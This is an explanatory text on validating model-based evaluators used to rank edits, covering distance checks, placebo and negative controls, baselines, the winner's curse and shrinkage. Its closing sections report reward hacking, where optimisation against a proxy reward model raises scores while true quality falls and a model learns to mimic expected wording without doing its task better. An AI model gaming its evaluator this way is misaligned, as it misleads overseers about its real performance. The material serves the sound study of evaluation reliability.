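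Surana and colleagues propose filtering out implausible designs using simple biophysical properties. For DNA, these are the mix of the four letters, the share of G and C, and the length of runs of a single letter. For proteins, they are molecular weight, the share of aromatic amino acids, the pH at which the protein has no net charge, water repellence and estimated stability. A design passes if every property falls within the middle 99% of values in a reference dataset. Each property excludes 1% of the reference sequences, so at least 95% of the reference proteins pass all five.

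Fewer than 30% of BootGen's DNA designs passed the filters, although it had ranked first in every retraining, while more than 90% of those from REINFORCE, which had ranked second to last, passed. For proteins, nine methods had pass rates above 85%, but GFN-AL's was 5.5% and none of BO-qEI's designs passed. ESM-1b disagreed most with the other predictors on these two methods. Without them, its rank correlation with the transformer rises from 0.13 to 0.81. The filters would therefore have removed most of the designs behind the disagreement, which is a good reason to use them. However, passing the filters shows only that a protein has ordinary chemistry, and it may still not glow.

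A user of a brain-response model could set similar limits on a video's length, loudness, brightness and number of cuts per minute.

### Distance to the nearest training examples

A more general check measures how far an edited input is from the closest training examples. Let φ(x) be the input's feature vector, the list of numbers inside the model just before its final output. The user computes this vector for the training inputs and for the edited input x′, then finds

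d(x′) = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x₍ₖ₎)‖,

where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest training input, often with k = 20 or 50. This number needs a comparison, so the user also computes it for real inputs that the model didn't train on. If x′ is farther away than 95% of those, it is unusual. The original needs the same check, because an edit may look distant only because its original already was.

An input can be close to the training data in a model's feature space and still be unlike it, because the model learns features that help with its own task and may discard everything else. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. A distance-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.537. The AUROC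 is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A large distance from the training data can also be a false alarm, since it may come from features that hardly affect the prediction. When Li and colleagues kept only the most informative directions in feature space, detection of unfamiliar images improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of those images to find the directions, and directions that worked for one set often failed on another.

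These problems are severe for models that predict a number. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) studied neural networks that predict properties of materials from their structure. The study kept whole groups, such as oxides or cubic crystals, out of training and tested whether 15 detectors could identify materials from those groups. Across 264 combinations of property, network and group, the average AUROC was 0.51 for the distance to the 20th nearest neighbour and 0.53 for the best detector.

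For three of the five properties, even a classifier trained on the correct labels couldn't find the new groups in the networks' features. One of the three was stiffness under compression, which a network may predict from density and average bond strength, and so discard information about the chemistry. The differences were still visible in plain descriptions of the materials' composition. It therefore makes sense to measure an input's distance from the training data using simple descriptions of the input as well as the model's own features.

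### A classifier told to separate edited from real inputs

A user with many edited inputs can train a classifier to tell them from real ones. The user labels edited inputs 1 and real inputs 0, trains the classifier on part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest. All versions of one video must go in the same part, or the classifier can succeed by memorising the video. Shuffling the labels and retraining, perhaps a hundred times, shows what accuracy to expect by chance. Five edits are far too few for this test, so the invented health department would have to run its editing process on a larger collection.

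With equal numbers of edited and real inputs, the best possible accuracy is

½ + ½·TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. A classifier with a true accuracy of 0.9 therefore implies a TV of at least 0.8, and much of what the editing process produces lies where real data are scarce. An accuracy near 0.5 means only that this classifier found no difference, and a better one might.

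High accuracy at telling edited inputs from real ones doesn't show that the content of the edit is the problem. Nebioglu and colleagues examined a detector of altered pictures that flagged 91% of real photos as fake after they went through only the editing tool's compress-and-redraw step, with no edit. Replacing every generated pixel with real content changed the rate by only about 1 percentage point, so the detector was responding to the tool. A placebo edit, which goes through the same tool without a meaningful change, can help show whether the evaluator also responds to the tool.

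### Disagreement among retrained models

Someone with access to the training data can also retrain the evaluator several times and compare the results. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) describes the usual method: train M predictors on different random resamples of the data and compute the variance of their outputs. To compare edits, it makes more sense to use the model contrasts, because errors that affect the original and the edit equally cancel out:

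u = (1/M) Σₘ (Δsₘ − Δs̄)²,

where Δsₘ is the contrast from model m and Δs̄ is the average contrast.

In the invented example, suppose five retrained models gave contrasts of 0.12, 0.09, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.11 for edit A, and 0.10, 0.11, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.10 for edit B. A has the higher contrast in three of the five retrainings, and both edits average 0.102, so the original gap of 0.02 between them is no reason to prefer A.

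Strong disagreement is a good reason to distrust a score, but agreement is weak evidence that it is right. To see why, write each model's contrast as

Δsₘ = τ + b + vₘ,

where τ is the real effect on the same scale, b is an error all the models share and vₘ is an independent error with variance σ². The variance between models reflects only vₘ. The average contrast has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/M, so adding models reduces the second term and leaves the first unchanged. If b is 0.10 and σ is 0.02, the models will agree closely and all be wrong by about 0.10.

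Models with the same training data are likely to share errors because they learn the same accidental patterns and lack the same examples. BootGen's five wins with DNA designs that mostly failed the filters may be an example. Li, Lu and colleagues add that models disagree less with more training data, even if none of it resembles the new input. In their experiment, a method based on this kind of uncertainty got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew.

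Even models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when language models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that looking for contradictions won't reveal a consistent shared error, because such an error produces none.

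Comparing different architectures is a stronger test than changing the seed, as the ESM-1b rankings show. Comparing models with different training data should be an even stronger test.

### How well the checks predict actual error

A model can still predict accurately on unusual inputs. In *MOOD*, the networks did worse on the unfamiliar materials in only 153 of the 264 combinations. Within those 153, the best detector worked better when the networks lost more accuracy (R² = 0.45). Its AUROC was about 0.18 higher when the error was twice as large, so the checks are more likely to catch severe failures than moderate ones. Refusing to predict for the materials that looked most unusual removed some bad predictions, but it achieved at most 37% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the errors.

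The results for brain-response models are somewhat more encouraging. In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026) scanned eight people looking at 284 artificial images, including noise, gratings and single words. Models trained on the same people's responses to natural scenes predicted these responses less accurately, and accuracy tended to be lower for classes of images farther from the natural scenes (ρ = −0.36). However, the researchers measured that distance between recorded brain responses, which nobody has for a new edit. In a separate test, they used a neural network's features to pick out natural images unlike the rest, and the models were less accurate on those too. This second distance can be computed for a new edit without a scan, but the test compared extreme groups rather than small edits.

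The artificial images also changed which model performed better. On natural scenes, a model based on AlexNet, an older image network, outperformed one based on a vision transformer in the early visual areas. On the artificial images, the transformer-based model performed better in both early and later areas.

*ODP-Bench* tests ten methods of predicting a model's accuracy without measured outcomes, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Most methods worked well on small photos with artificial damage such as blur or noise, but often failed on natural shifts. One method predicts accuracy from how often models agree. The rank correlation between its predictions and the models' real accuracy was 0.99 on the damaged photos but −0.64 on tissue images from different hospitals, where it tended to rank worse models higher. On the three datasets with unusual combinations, such as blond men, no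 more than one method had a correlation above 0.7. The methods did much better when only the backgrounds of photos changed, perhaps because the relation between picture and label stayed much the same.

A shift can also make code models less accurate while being hard to detect. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes one that substantially reduced the accuracy of code classifiers, yet no detector reached an AUROC of 0.59.

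A warning from these checks is therefore worth acting on, but a clean result says little about whether the score is accurate.

### Learned metrics on generated images and translations

Image-quality metrics are a useful test case because researchers can ask people to judge the same edits. Singh and colleagues compared 73 of them with human choices between versions of the same underwater photo, using four existing datasets and a new study with 20 raters. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

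κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of matching choices and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The median κ between two raters in the new study was 0.41. No metric reached that level on all five sets, and the best had a κ of 0.23 on its worst set.

The five learned metrics with known training data had a κ between 0.60 and 0.92 on that data, but never above 0.31 on data from other laboratories. On three of the five sets, three general image-scoring models, none trained on people's ratings of underwater photos, did better than every specialised metric that had not been trained on the same laboratory's data. A metric's published accuracy may therefore mostly reflect how well it predicts the ratings one laboratory collected for its photos.

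UCIQE, one of the most common metrics, is a fixed formula that gives higher scores for more colour variation, contrast and saturation. For the seven types of edit that most people rejected, it scored the edited photo higher in 91% of pairs. When the researchers sharpened photos and boosted their colours and contrast 20 times over, 1% of human votes favoured the results, while UCIQE scored the edited version higher for every photo.

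Singh and colleagues also asked Nano Banana Pro, a Google image generator, to copy a photo exactly, then fed each copy back in, 50 times in all. Noise grew by a factor of about 2.5 and the colours shifted, but only 22 of 73 scores were below their starting value at every checkpoint. At the last copy, 38 were below it. A stable score therefore can't be taken as evidence that a generated copy is faithful. The test doesn't prove that the other scores conflicted with viewers' judgments, because nobody asked people to compare early and late copies.

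Translation has a similar problem. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) combined several learned metrics and language-model judges to rank entries in an annual competition. It cautions that the metrics often correlate highly with one another and that developers may have optimised their systems using the same kind of judge. Researchers had mostly validated the metrics on single sentences, but the competition used whole paragraphs. For the final results, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports judgements by professional annotators.

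### Dropping, changing or marking an edit

Dropping an edit from the ranking is best when its score has no sensible interpretation. This can happen, for example, when a file is in a format the model can't handle, a design fails a basic plausibility filter, or a contrast changes sign from one retrained model to the next. Dropping an edit means only that this evaluator can't judge it, not that the edit is bad.

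The user can often bring an edit closer to real data instead. If edit A in the invented example has a computer-generated opening shot, the editor could film a similar one. If the faster version has an unusual frame rate, exporting it again at the original rate may be enough. Some image tools can keep the original pixels outside the edited area. A protein designer can limit the number of mutations to the range in the training data. The user then has to score the new version and, if it wins, use it rather than the first version, because the new score doesn't apply to the first.

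Sometimes making the unfamiliar part of an edit more ordinary would remove the idea behind it. The user can then keep the edit and mark it, noting which check it failed and by how much. Its score shouldn't decide whether it goes forward. If the department can afford to test three versions on viewers, it could choose two by score and reserve the third for a marked edit that its staff have other reasons to believe in.

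## Control edits that need no human data

A user can also test an evaluator on edits whose correct result is obvious in advance. Saving a video again at the same quality doesn't change what viewers remember from it, so the model's prediction should barely change. Muting the sentence that contains the advice almost certainly makes fewer people remember the advice, so the prediction should fall. These tests take some computing time but no new measurements.

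It is best to run the controls and decide what counts as a failure before looking at the ranking, because someone who already favours a particular edit can easily explain away a control that counts against it.

| Control | A pass means | A failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo edit: same tools, no intended change | Processing alone hardly moves the score | Some or all of a contrast may come from the editing tool |
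| Edit of known direction | The score registers at least one change that matters | The score misses a change that would affect the target outcome |
| One edit at several strengths | The score moves steadily with the amount | The score jumps, wanders or responds to the tool |
| Reversed edit | The direction of the change affects the score | Any change pushes the score the same way |
| Trivial baseline, such as loudness or text length | The ranking contains more than that one feature | A much cheaper measure gives the same ranking |
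| Shuffled pairing | The score depends on which parts belong together | The score ignores the match in question |

### Placebo edits

The mildest control is to score the same file twice without editing it. A brain-response model should return the same score both times, but a language model often won't. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for language models that grade text, points out that these models can give different verdicts on an identical prompt. So if a verdict changes after a rewording, the rewording may not be the cause.

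A stronger placebo goes through the whole editing process. For an edit made in ordinary software, this means opening the video and exporting it unchanged. For a new shot generated by an AI tool, it means asking the same tool to regenerate the original shot with no intended change. Each edit needs placebos made with its own tools, because a plain export doesn't test how the evaluator responds to generated pictures.

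An edit that adds information needs a placebo that adds comparable material without the useful content. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether written explanations helped two language models make correct judgements. Accuracy was 47.9% with real explanations, 45.8% with placebo explanations and 45.0% with none. Without the placebo, readers might have credited the content of the explanations with the full 2.9-point gain over no explanation. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with 240 judgements per type of explanation, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a few points.

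In the notation used earlier for ranking, the contrast of an edit is a·τ + b + e. A placebo's real effect τ is zero, so its contrast is b + e, the shared bias plus the edit-specific error. The mean contrast over many placebos estimates b, and the standard deviation of those contrasts estimates the spread of e. This estimate of the spread is probably too low, since a real edit also changes the content and can cause errors that no placebo would.

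A placebo must also have no real effect on the outcome. If regenerating a shot makes a caption easier to read, it may actually improve recall, and subtracting the placebo average would then remove part of a real effect. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests language models on altered questions, used GPT-5 to compare 2,400 altered questions with their originals and found that five had changed meaning, typically because the alteration touched a logical expression or mathematical notation. For a video, a few colleagues can watch both versions and look for differences.

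### Tiers in the invented example

Suppose the health department makes 20 placebo versions of its video, and their contrasts average +0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two equally good edits then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.028, and 95% of such differences are smaller in size than 1.96 × 0.028 ≈ 0.055. The department should treat two edits as tied if their contrasts differ by less than 0.055.

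| Edit (invented example) | Model contrast | Minus placebo average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.12 | +0.09 | First |
| B | +0.10 | +0.07 | First |
| C | +0.03 | 0.00 | Second |
| D | +0.01 | −0.02 | Second |
| E | −0.07 | −0.10 | Third |

A and B are only 0.02 apart, and so are C and D. The gaps between B and C (0.07) and between D and E (0.08) are large enough to count as differences.

A single placebo usually scores within about 0.04 of the placebo average, so between −0.01 and +0.07. C and D fall inside that range, so their positive scores are no evidence that they beat the original, because a placebo could have scored the same. A and B are above the range, so the evaluator is responding to something in them besides the processing.

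C and D may still have an effect. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) explains why a matching placebo can mislead. In its test, a placebo rule labelled some authors as users of language models. Real users were over-represented in that group by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, so the placebo could have reproduced a real association. In the department's case, C might help viewers in a way the readout doesn't capture, or by too little to stand out from the noise.

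The tiers are a little uncertain. With twenty placebos, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.015 to 0.029. At the upper end, two edits would need to differ by 0.08 to be distinguishable, and B would no longer be clearly ahead of C. Making more placebos is an easy way to settle this. Edits also don't always fall into neat tiers. If three edits were spaced 0.04 apart, the first would clearly beat the third, but neither would be distinguishable from the second.

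### Negative controls for simulated participants

When a language model stands in for people, researchers need another kind of placebo. The prompt might describe a participant only as a 30-year-old man, so the model fills in everything else, partly from the message he receives. If one version of a health coach uses technical language, the model may simulate a keen athlete. The two versions are then tested on different kinds of people, even though the researcher gave the same description for both.

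In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) detect this with negative control outcomes, which are questions whose answers the intervention can't change, such as those about a participant's race or citizenship. For most models, they simulated 100 people 30 times each under two conditions. In one experiment, the conditions were different leading statements before a political survey question. In two others, a chatbot either praised or criticized a book or film. In most cases, the simulated people's fixed traits and views differed substantially between conditions.

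Lin and colleagues measured these differences by total variation distance, which averages above zero by chance alone. For example, if the simulated person gives each of two possible answers half the time, the distance with 30 answers per condition averages about 0.10 even if nothing has changed. Running the same condition twice shows how much distance to expect by chance.

Adding details about each person often reduced the drift, but only if the details were relevant. For several models in the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status increased the drift at first, while adding religion and answers to related questions reduced it.

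A negative control can also miss a problem. In the book experiment, some models gave nearly the same demographic answers across conditions, yet the estimated effect kept changing as the researchers added details.

### Known direction, several strengths and reversal

It is easier to make an edit that is certainly bad than one that is certainly good. The department could mute the advice, cut it or cover the caption that repeats it. If the video scores just as high without the advice, the readout isn't measuring memory for the advice. A readout that averages one brain region could well fail this test, since it may depend mostly on the pictures.

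Testing one edit at several strengths shows whether the score follows the amount of change. If the video repeats its advice four times, the editor can mute one, two, three or all four repetitions. The four edited versions can be ranked in 24 orders, so a score unrelated to the edit would produce the expected order about 4% of the time. A score that drops sharply after the first muting and then stays flat may be responding to the sudden silence. The test works only if the real effect keeps rising or keeps falling as the edit gets stronger. Slightly louder music may help viewers remember and much louder music may annoy them, so a score that rises and then falls with the volume could be correct.

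A reversed edit makes the opposite change, for instance slowing a video down instead of speeding it up. If the two real effects are equal and opposite, the contrasts are

Δs₊ = a·τ + b + e₊ and Δs₋ = −a·τ + b + e₋.

Half the difference between the faster and slower versions' score changes estimates a·τ, and half their sum estimates b. Suppose the faster version scores +0.05 and the slower one +0.04. Half the difference is 0.005 and half the sum is 0.045, so nearly all of the faster version's apparent gain comes from changing the speed at all rather than from increasing it. The calculation fails if the original speed was already the best or worst possible, because both changes would then have real effects in the same direction.

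### Li and Ji's message probes

Li and Ji combined several of these controls in their study of climate messages. They had GPT-5.4 paraphrase each of three messages, rewrite it without the persuasive content, and rewrite it with the argument reversed. One original stated that 99% of climate scientists agree that climate change is happening, mainly because of human activity. The version without the persuasive content described the causes as still under study, and the reversed version attributed climate change to natural cycles. Li and Ji reviewed the rewrites and reran the simulation with gpt-4o-mini.

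Predicted attitudes mostly followed the direction of the argument. Reversing the message about scientists lowered its predicted effect on belief by 4.49 points out of 100 and on policy support by 3.71. Reversing a message about growing public concern, so that it described concern as shrinking, lowered the predicted effects by 2.37 and 2.15.

Predicted behaviour showed no such pattern. For the message about scientists, the predicted effect on environmental action changed by −0.36 points after the paraphrase, +3.46 after the persuasive content was removed and −1.27 after the reversal. If the predicted effect tracked the strength of the argument, removing the persuasive content should have lowered it.

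The paper describes these numbers as changes in signed error in one place and changes in absolute error in another, so their exact values are somewhat uncertain. The two are the same if the model overestimates the effect both before and after the rewrite, which seems likely for attitudes but is less clear for action. The reversal was also only partial, because the reversed message still stated that 99% of experts agree the Earth is warming.

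Li and Ji then tried to fix the fault with instructions. When they told the model to infer views and behaviour separately, its error in predicting behaviour rose for all three messages, by 2.3 to 3.4 points. When they told it that behaviour often changes less and more slowly than views, the error fell by 2.06 points for the message about scientists but rose by 8.05 for one that asked people to imagine their future selves. An evaluator can evidently pass controls on one outcome and fail them on another, so someone who cares about behaviour needs controls on predicted behaviour.

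### Trivial baselines

Anyone who ranks inputs with a predictive model should check whether a very simple measure produces the same ranking. The measure could be loudness, brightness or the number of cuts for videos, and length for text. In the YouTube study, soundtrack loudness did about as well as the predicted brain response.

If the department's ranking matches the order of loudness, the evaluator might still be right, because louder advice may be easier to remember. The editor can set all the versions to the same loudness and score them again. If A's lead disappears, turning up the volume of the original might help as much as the edit.

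The user should choose the baselines in advance, since some will match by luck. Five edits can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those either match a given ranking exactly or differ from it by one swap of neighbours. An unrelated baseline therefore comes that close about 4% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten independent baselines does is about 35%.

In the mathematics questions of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the right answer always appears in a box and the wrong one always follows a heading. A rule that picked the boxed answer would therefore be 100% accurate without doing any mathematics. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats, and reward models' accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. The rule's accuracy would have fallen to zero, so the models were also relying on the content, but part of their original accuracy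 came from the format.

Predicting that nothing has any effect is another useful baseline. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments. By a standard statistical test, 58 of the predictions matched the human result to within 0.2 standard deviations. A prediction of zero would have passed the same test in 42 of those 58 cases. GPT-4 passed in the other 16 cases, where zero failed. A model with the same noise and no response to the treatments would be expected to do this in 1.6 cases, so GPT-4's predictions contained some information about the treatments' effects.

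### Shuffled pairings and noise

A shuffled control keeps all the material and breaks only the connection between its parts. Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues (2026) used one in *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, which applies TRIBE v2, Meta's model for predicting brain responses, to the reverse task of working out from a brain scan which picture a person was looking at. Scans are scarce, so they added the model's predicted responses to other pictures as training data, then tested the result on real scans. In the best case, the right picture was among the top ten guesses 68% more often than without the added data.

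More training examples of any kind might have produced this gain. Benchetrit and colleagues therefore replaced the predicted responses with random noise, and the decoders did worse. They also shuffled the predicted responses among the pictures. Decoders trained on correct pairings did better than those trained on shuffled ones by 0.8 to 4.3 percentage points on one dataset and 3.0 to 10.9 on the other, depending on the type of decoder and the amount of added data. The average difference was positive for all eight people.

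This is good evidence that TRIBE v2's predictions contain information about the particular picture. It is weaker evidence that they can be used to compare edits, since two versions of a video differ much less than two photographs do. TRIBE v2 takes video, so the researchers had to turn each still picture into a clip. As a kind of placebo, they varied how they made the clip, and it made little difference whether it lasted three seconds, lasted five seconds or slowly panned across the picture.

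Those tests needed real scans, but a user can shuffle inputs without any. A reward model should score a good answer much lower when the answer is paired with a different question. The department could replace the soundtrack of both the original and edit A with the same one from another video. If edit A still outscores the original by the same amount, its lead doesn't depend on how its pictures fit the spoken advice.

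### Rewrites that keep the meaning

Most published placebo tests of this kind involve reward models and language-model judges, because text is easy to rewrite without changing its meaning. Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models with 28 kinds of change. Some were mild, such as extra spaces, typing errors and paraphrases, while others were deliberately confusing, such as writing "bad" after every line of the better program and "good" after every line of the worse one. Most of the changes applied equally to both answers in a pair, so the better answer should still have scored higher, even if the changes made the text uglier.

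Accuracy fell for all types of model, sometimes to below chance. The most accurate classifier on the original pairs no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes. Wu and colleagues also trained three kinds of reward model: one in the standard way, one with paraphrased answers added to the training data, and one with a penalty for giving an answer and its paraphrase different scores. The table compares the standard model with the penalised one, which lost the least accuracy when the text changed.

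| Type of question | Standard model, original text | Standard model, changed text | Standard model's drop from paraphrasing alone | Penalised model, changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points | 69.1% |

The penalty made the model more robust even to changes that were not in its training data, but lowered its accuracy on the original text by 2 to 6 points. The drops from paraphrasing may be slightly overstated, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and some may have made the better answer worse.

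*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on sets of four answers, keeping the answers fixed while wording each question three ways. The most accurate model ranked the answers identically under all three wordings in 57.95% of cases. A small language model that wrote out the whole ranking did so in only 1.64%, although it picked the better answer in 58% of pairs. A far larger one picked the better answer in nearly 70% of pairs, about the same as the most accurate model, but gave identical rankings in only 16% of cases. Accuracy on pairs is therefore a poor guide to whether a ranking will stay the same when the question is reworded.

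Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Zhou and Li also tested two chatbots as implicit reward models, which score an answer by how much training on human preferences raised its probability. The chatbots kept their rankings in 56% to 59% of cases but ranked only about 55% of pairs correctly, barely better than guessing.

The wording of a judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that instructions meant to be equivalent produced systematically different verdicts in experiments with 12 datasets and six families of judges. Anyone who uses a language-model judge should treat the instructions as part of the readout and repeat the ranking with several versions of them.

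In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) combined placebo edits with edits of known direction. They tested four judges, all now well behind the best models, and counted how often each gave the expected verdict. The table shows averages over the four judges.

| Change to the text | Misuse requests | Harmful content | Student essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copy) | 83% | 68% | 38% |
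| Layout only, three kinds | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict | 50% | 63% | Not tested |

The first row makes it hard to accept Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes in formatting do more damage than changes in wording. The judges gave the expected mark to 38% of unchanged essays and 60% of paraphrased ones, and paraphrasing an essay shouldn't make it easier to mark. Each test used only about ten original texts, and a judge could fail by disagreeing with the expected verdict from the start. The last row is more worrying, because the judges were right only half the time when an answer to a misuse request had changed enough to deserve the opposite verdict. The placebo tests alone would miss this problem, since a judge that never changed its verdict would do very well on them.

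### Passing every control

The department can fix some failures by subtracting the placebo average or equalising the loudness. But if the score stays the same after the editor mutes the advice, the department should discard the ranking, however plausible it looks.

Passing the controls is much weaker evidence than failing them, because they test the score only on control edits, while the ranking depends on the score's errors on other edits. For example, an evaluator that measures only how clearly viewers can hear the advice would give placebos a contrast near zero, score the muted versions lower in the right order, and show a large change when the soundtrack is swapped. It would pass these controls but be useless for choosing between two opening shots.

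Shao and colleagues tested a model with a control whose expected direction was known, in a case where human results were also available. They simulated two experiments in which researchers told people how many of their compatriots shared a view about climate change. People who had underestimated the number most should have raised their beliefs about others most. The participants simulated by Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed this pattern, so the model passed. But their beliefs about others rose by only 0.065 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.351 among real people. The control tested only the direction of the response, so without the human results the researchers could not have known that the simulated rise was less than a fifth of the real one.

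## Picking the best of many edits

The health department in the invented example has five edits. An AI tool could generate a hundred, and the brain-response model could score them all, overnight. A larger pool is more likely to contain a very good edit, but it is also more likely to contain one that the model badly overrates. Both kinds end up at the top of the ranking.

### Why the top score is too high

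Suppose each score is the real effect plus an error, s = τ + e, and the evaluator is unbiased, so the errors average zero over all the candidates. The winner's error still averages more than zero, because a candidate with a positive error is more likely to win.

Suppose τ and e are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2, and τ and e each account on average for half of any given score because they have the same distribution. If m is the expected largest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution, the top score averages √2·m, and the real effect behind it averages half of that.

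| Candidates | Average top score | Average real effect of the top scorer | Average best real effect available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Scoring more candidates still helps in this case, because the real effect of the top-scoring candidate keeps rising. But that effect is only about half of what its score predicts.

In *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has a score about 1.8 above its own real effect and 1.0 above the best real effect available. Its real effect is about 0.7 below that of the best candidate. When choosing among edits, the 1.8 gap matters for forecasting the benefit, but someone who only wants a good edit loses just 0.7.

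Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of classroom auctions in which students bid for a jar worth $8.00 and the winning bid averaged $10.01. The review also found that groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some profit.

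### Shrinkage

The standard correction pulls each score towards the average:

E[τ | s] = μ + λ(s − μ), with λ = Var(τ) / (Var(τ) + Var(e)),

where μ is the average real effect among the candidates. In the example above, μ is 0 and λ is ½, so a score of 3.5 becomes an expected effect of about 1.8. The same formula applies to the winner as to any other candidate. If the candidates are independent, knowing that the others scored lower adds nothing about the winner's real effect once its own score is known.

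To estimate λ, a user needs the variance of the scores and the variance of the errors. In the invented example, the five contrasts have a standard deviation of 0.076 and the placebo edits one of 0.02, which gives λ = 1 − 0.02²/0.076² ≈ 0.93. Edit A's +0.12 would shrink only to +0.11. But real edits can cause errors that placebos don't. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.05, λ would be 0.57 and A would shrink to +0.08. (The department would still have to subtract the placebo average from either figure, and five edits are too few to estimate a variance well.)

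Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking if λ is the same for every candidate, but it can change which candidate ranks first when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose real effects have mean 0 and variance 1, and the error variance is 0.25 for ordinary re-cuts and 4 for computer-generated scenes. A re-cut that scores 1.5 then has an expected effect of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, while a generated scene that scores 3 has an expected effect of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

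*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to online experiments at Meta. The amount of shrinkage varies between experiments, which makes the result less sensitive to a wrong assumption about the usual size of real effects.

### When the search uses the scores

The calculations so far assume that all the candidates were made before any were scored. A generator tuned against the evaluator instead changes an input, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats this thousands of times. This process steers it toward inputs that the evaluator scores too highly, which random candidates include only by chance.

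Real effects usually have a maximum, such as every viewer of a video remembering its advice, but the score can often keep rising past it, and any increase beyond that point has to come from error. This probably happened with the DNA designs that repeated one letter 50 times and outscored every sequence in the predictor's data.

Language-model prompts can go wrong in the same way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a prompt change that raised a model's score for the quality of its stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had learned to mimic the expected wording but was no more precise at finding defects, its actual task.

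A human editor can do this too. If the department's editor keeps adjusting edit A and rescoring it until the score stops rising, the final version of A has been picked from all the versions scored.

### The 2022 reward-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to measure this effect carefully for reward models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

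Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot generates n answers and the proxy selects the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot so that its answers score higher. They measured how far each method moved the answers from the original chatbot's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

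The proxy score kept rising as optimisation continued, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly it erodes. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

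Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks and less decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Shrinkage can't explain the decline, because with independent, normally distributed errors, a higher score always means a higher expected real effect, even if the increase is smaller than it looks. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was that optimisation pushed the answers outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length has stopped helping.

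The models in this experiment are tiny by current standards. The gold model was also only a model of human preferences, so the experiment does not measure any gap between the gold model's scores and what people want.

### Later work on the shape of the curve

Researchers have since worked out when the decline happens. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that an imperfect proxy does not always cause a decline, because an error that shifts every answer's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) proved that under certain conditions the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. They call the point where it starts to fall the hacking threshold.

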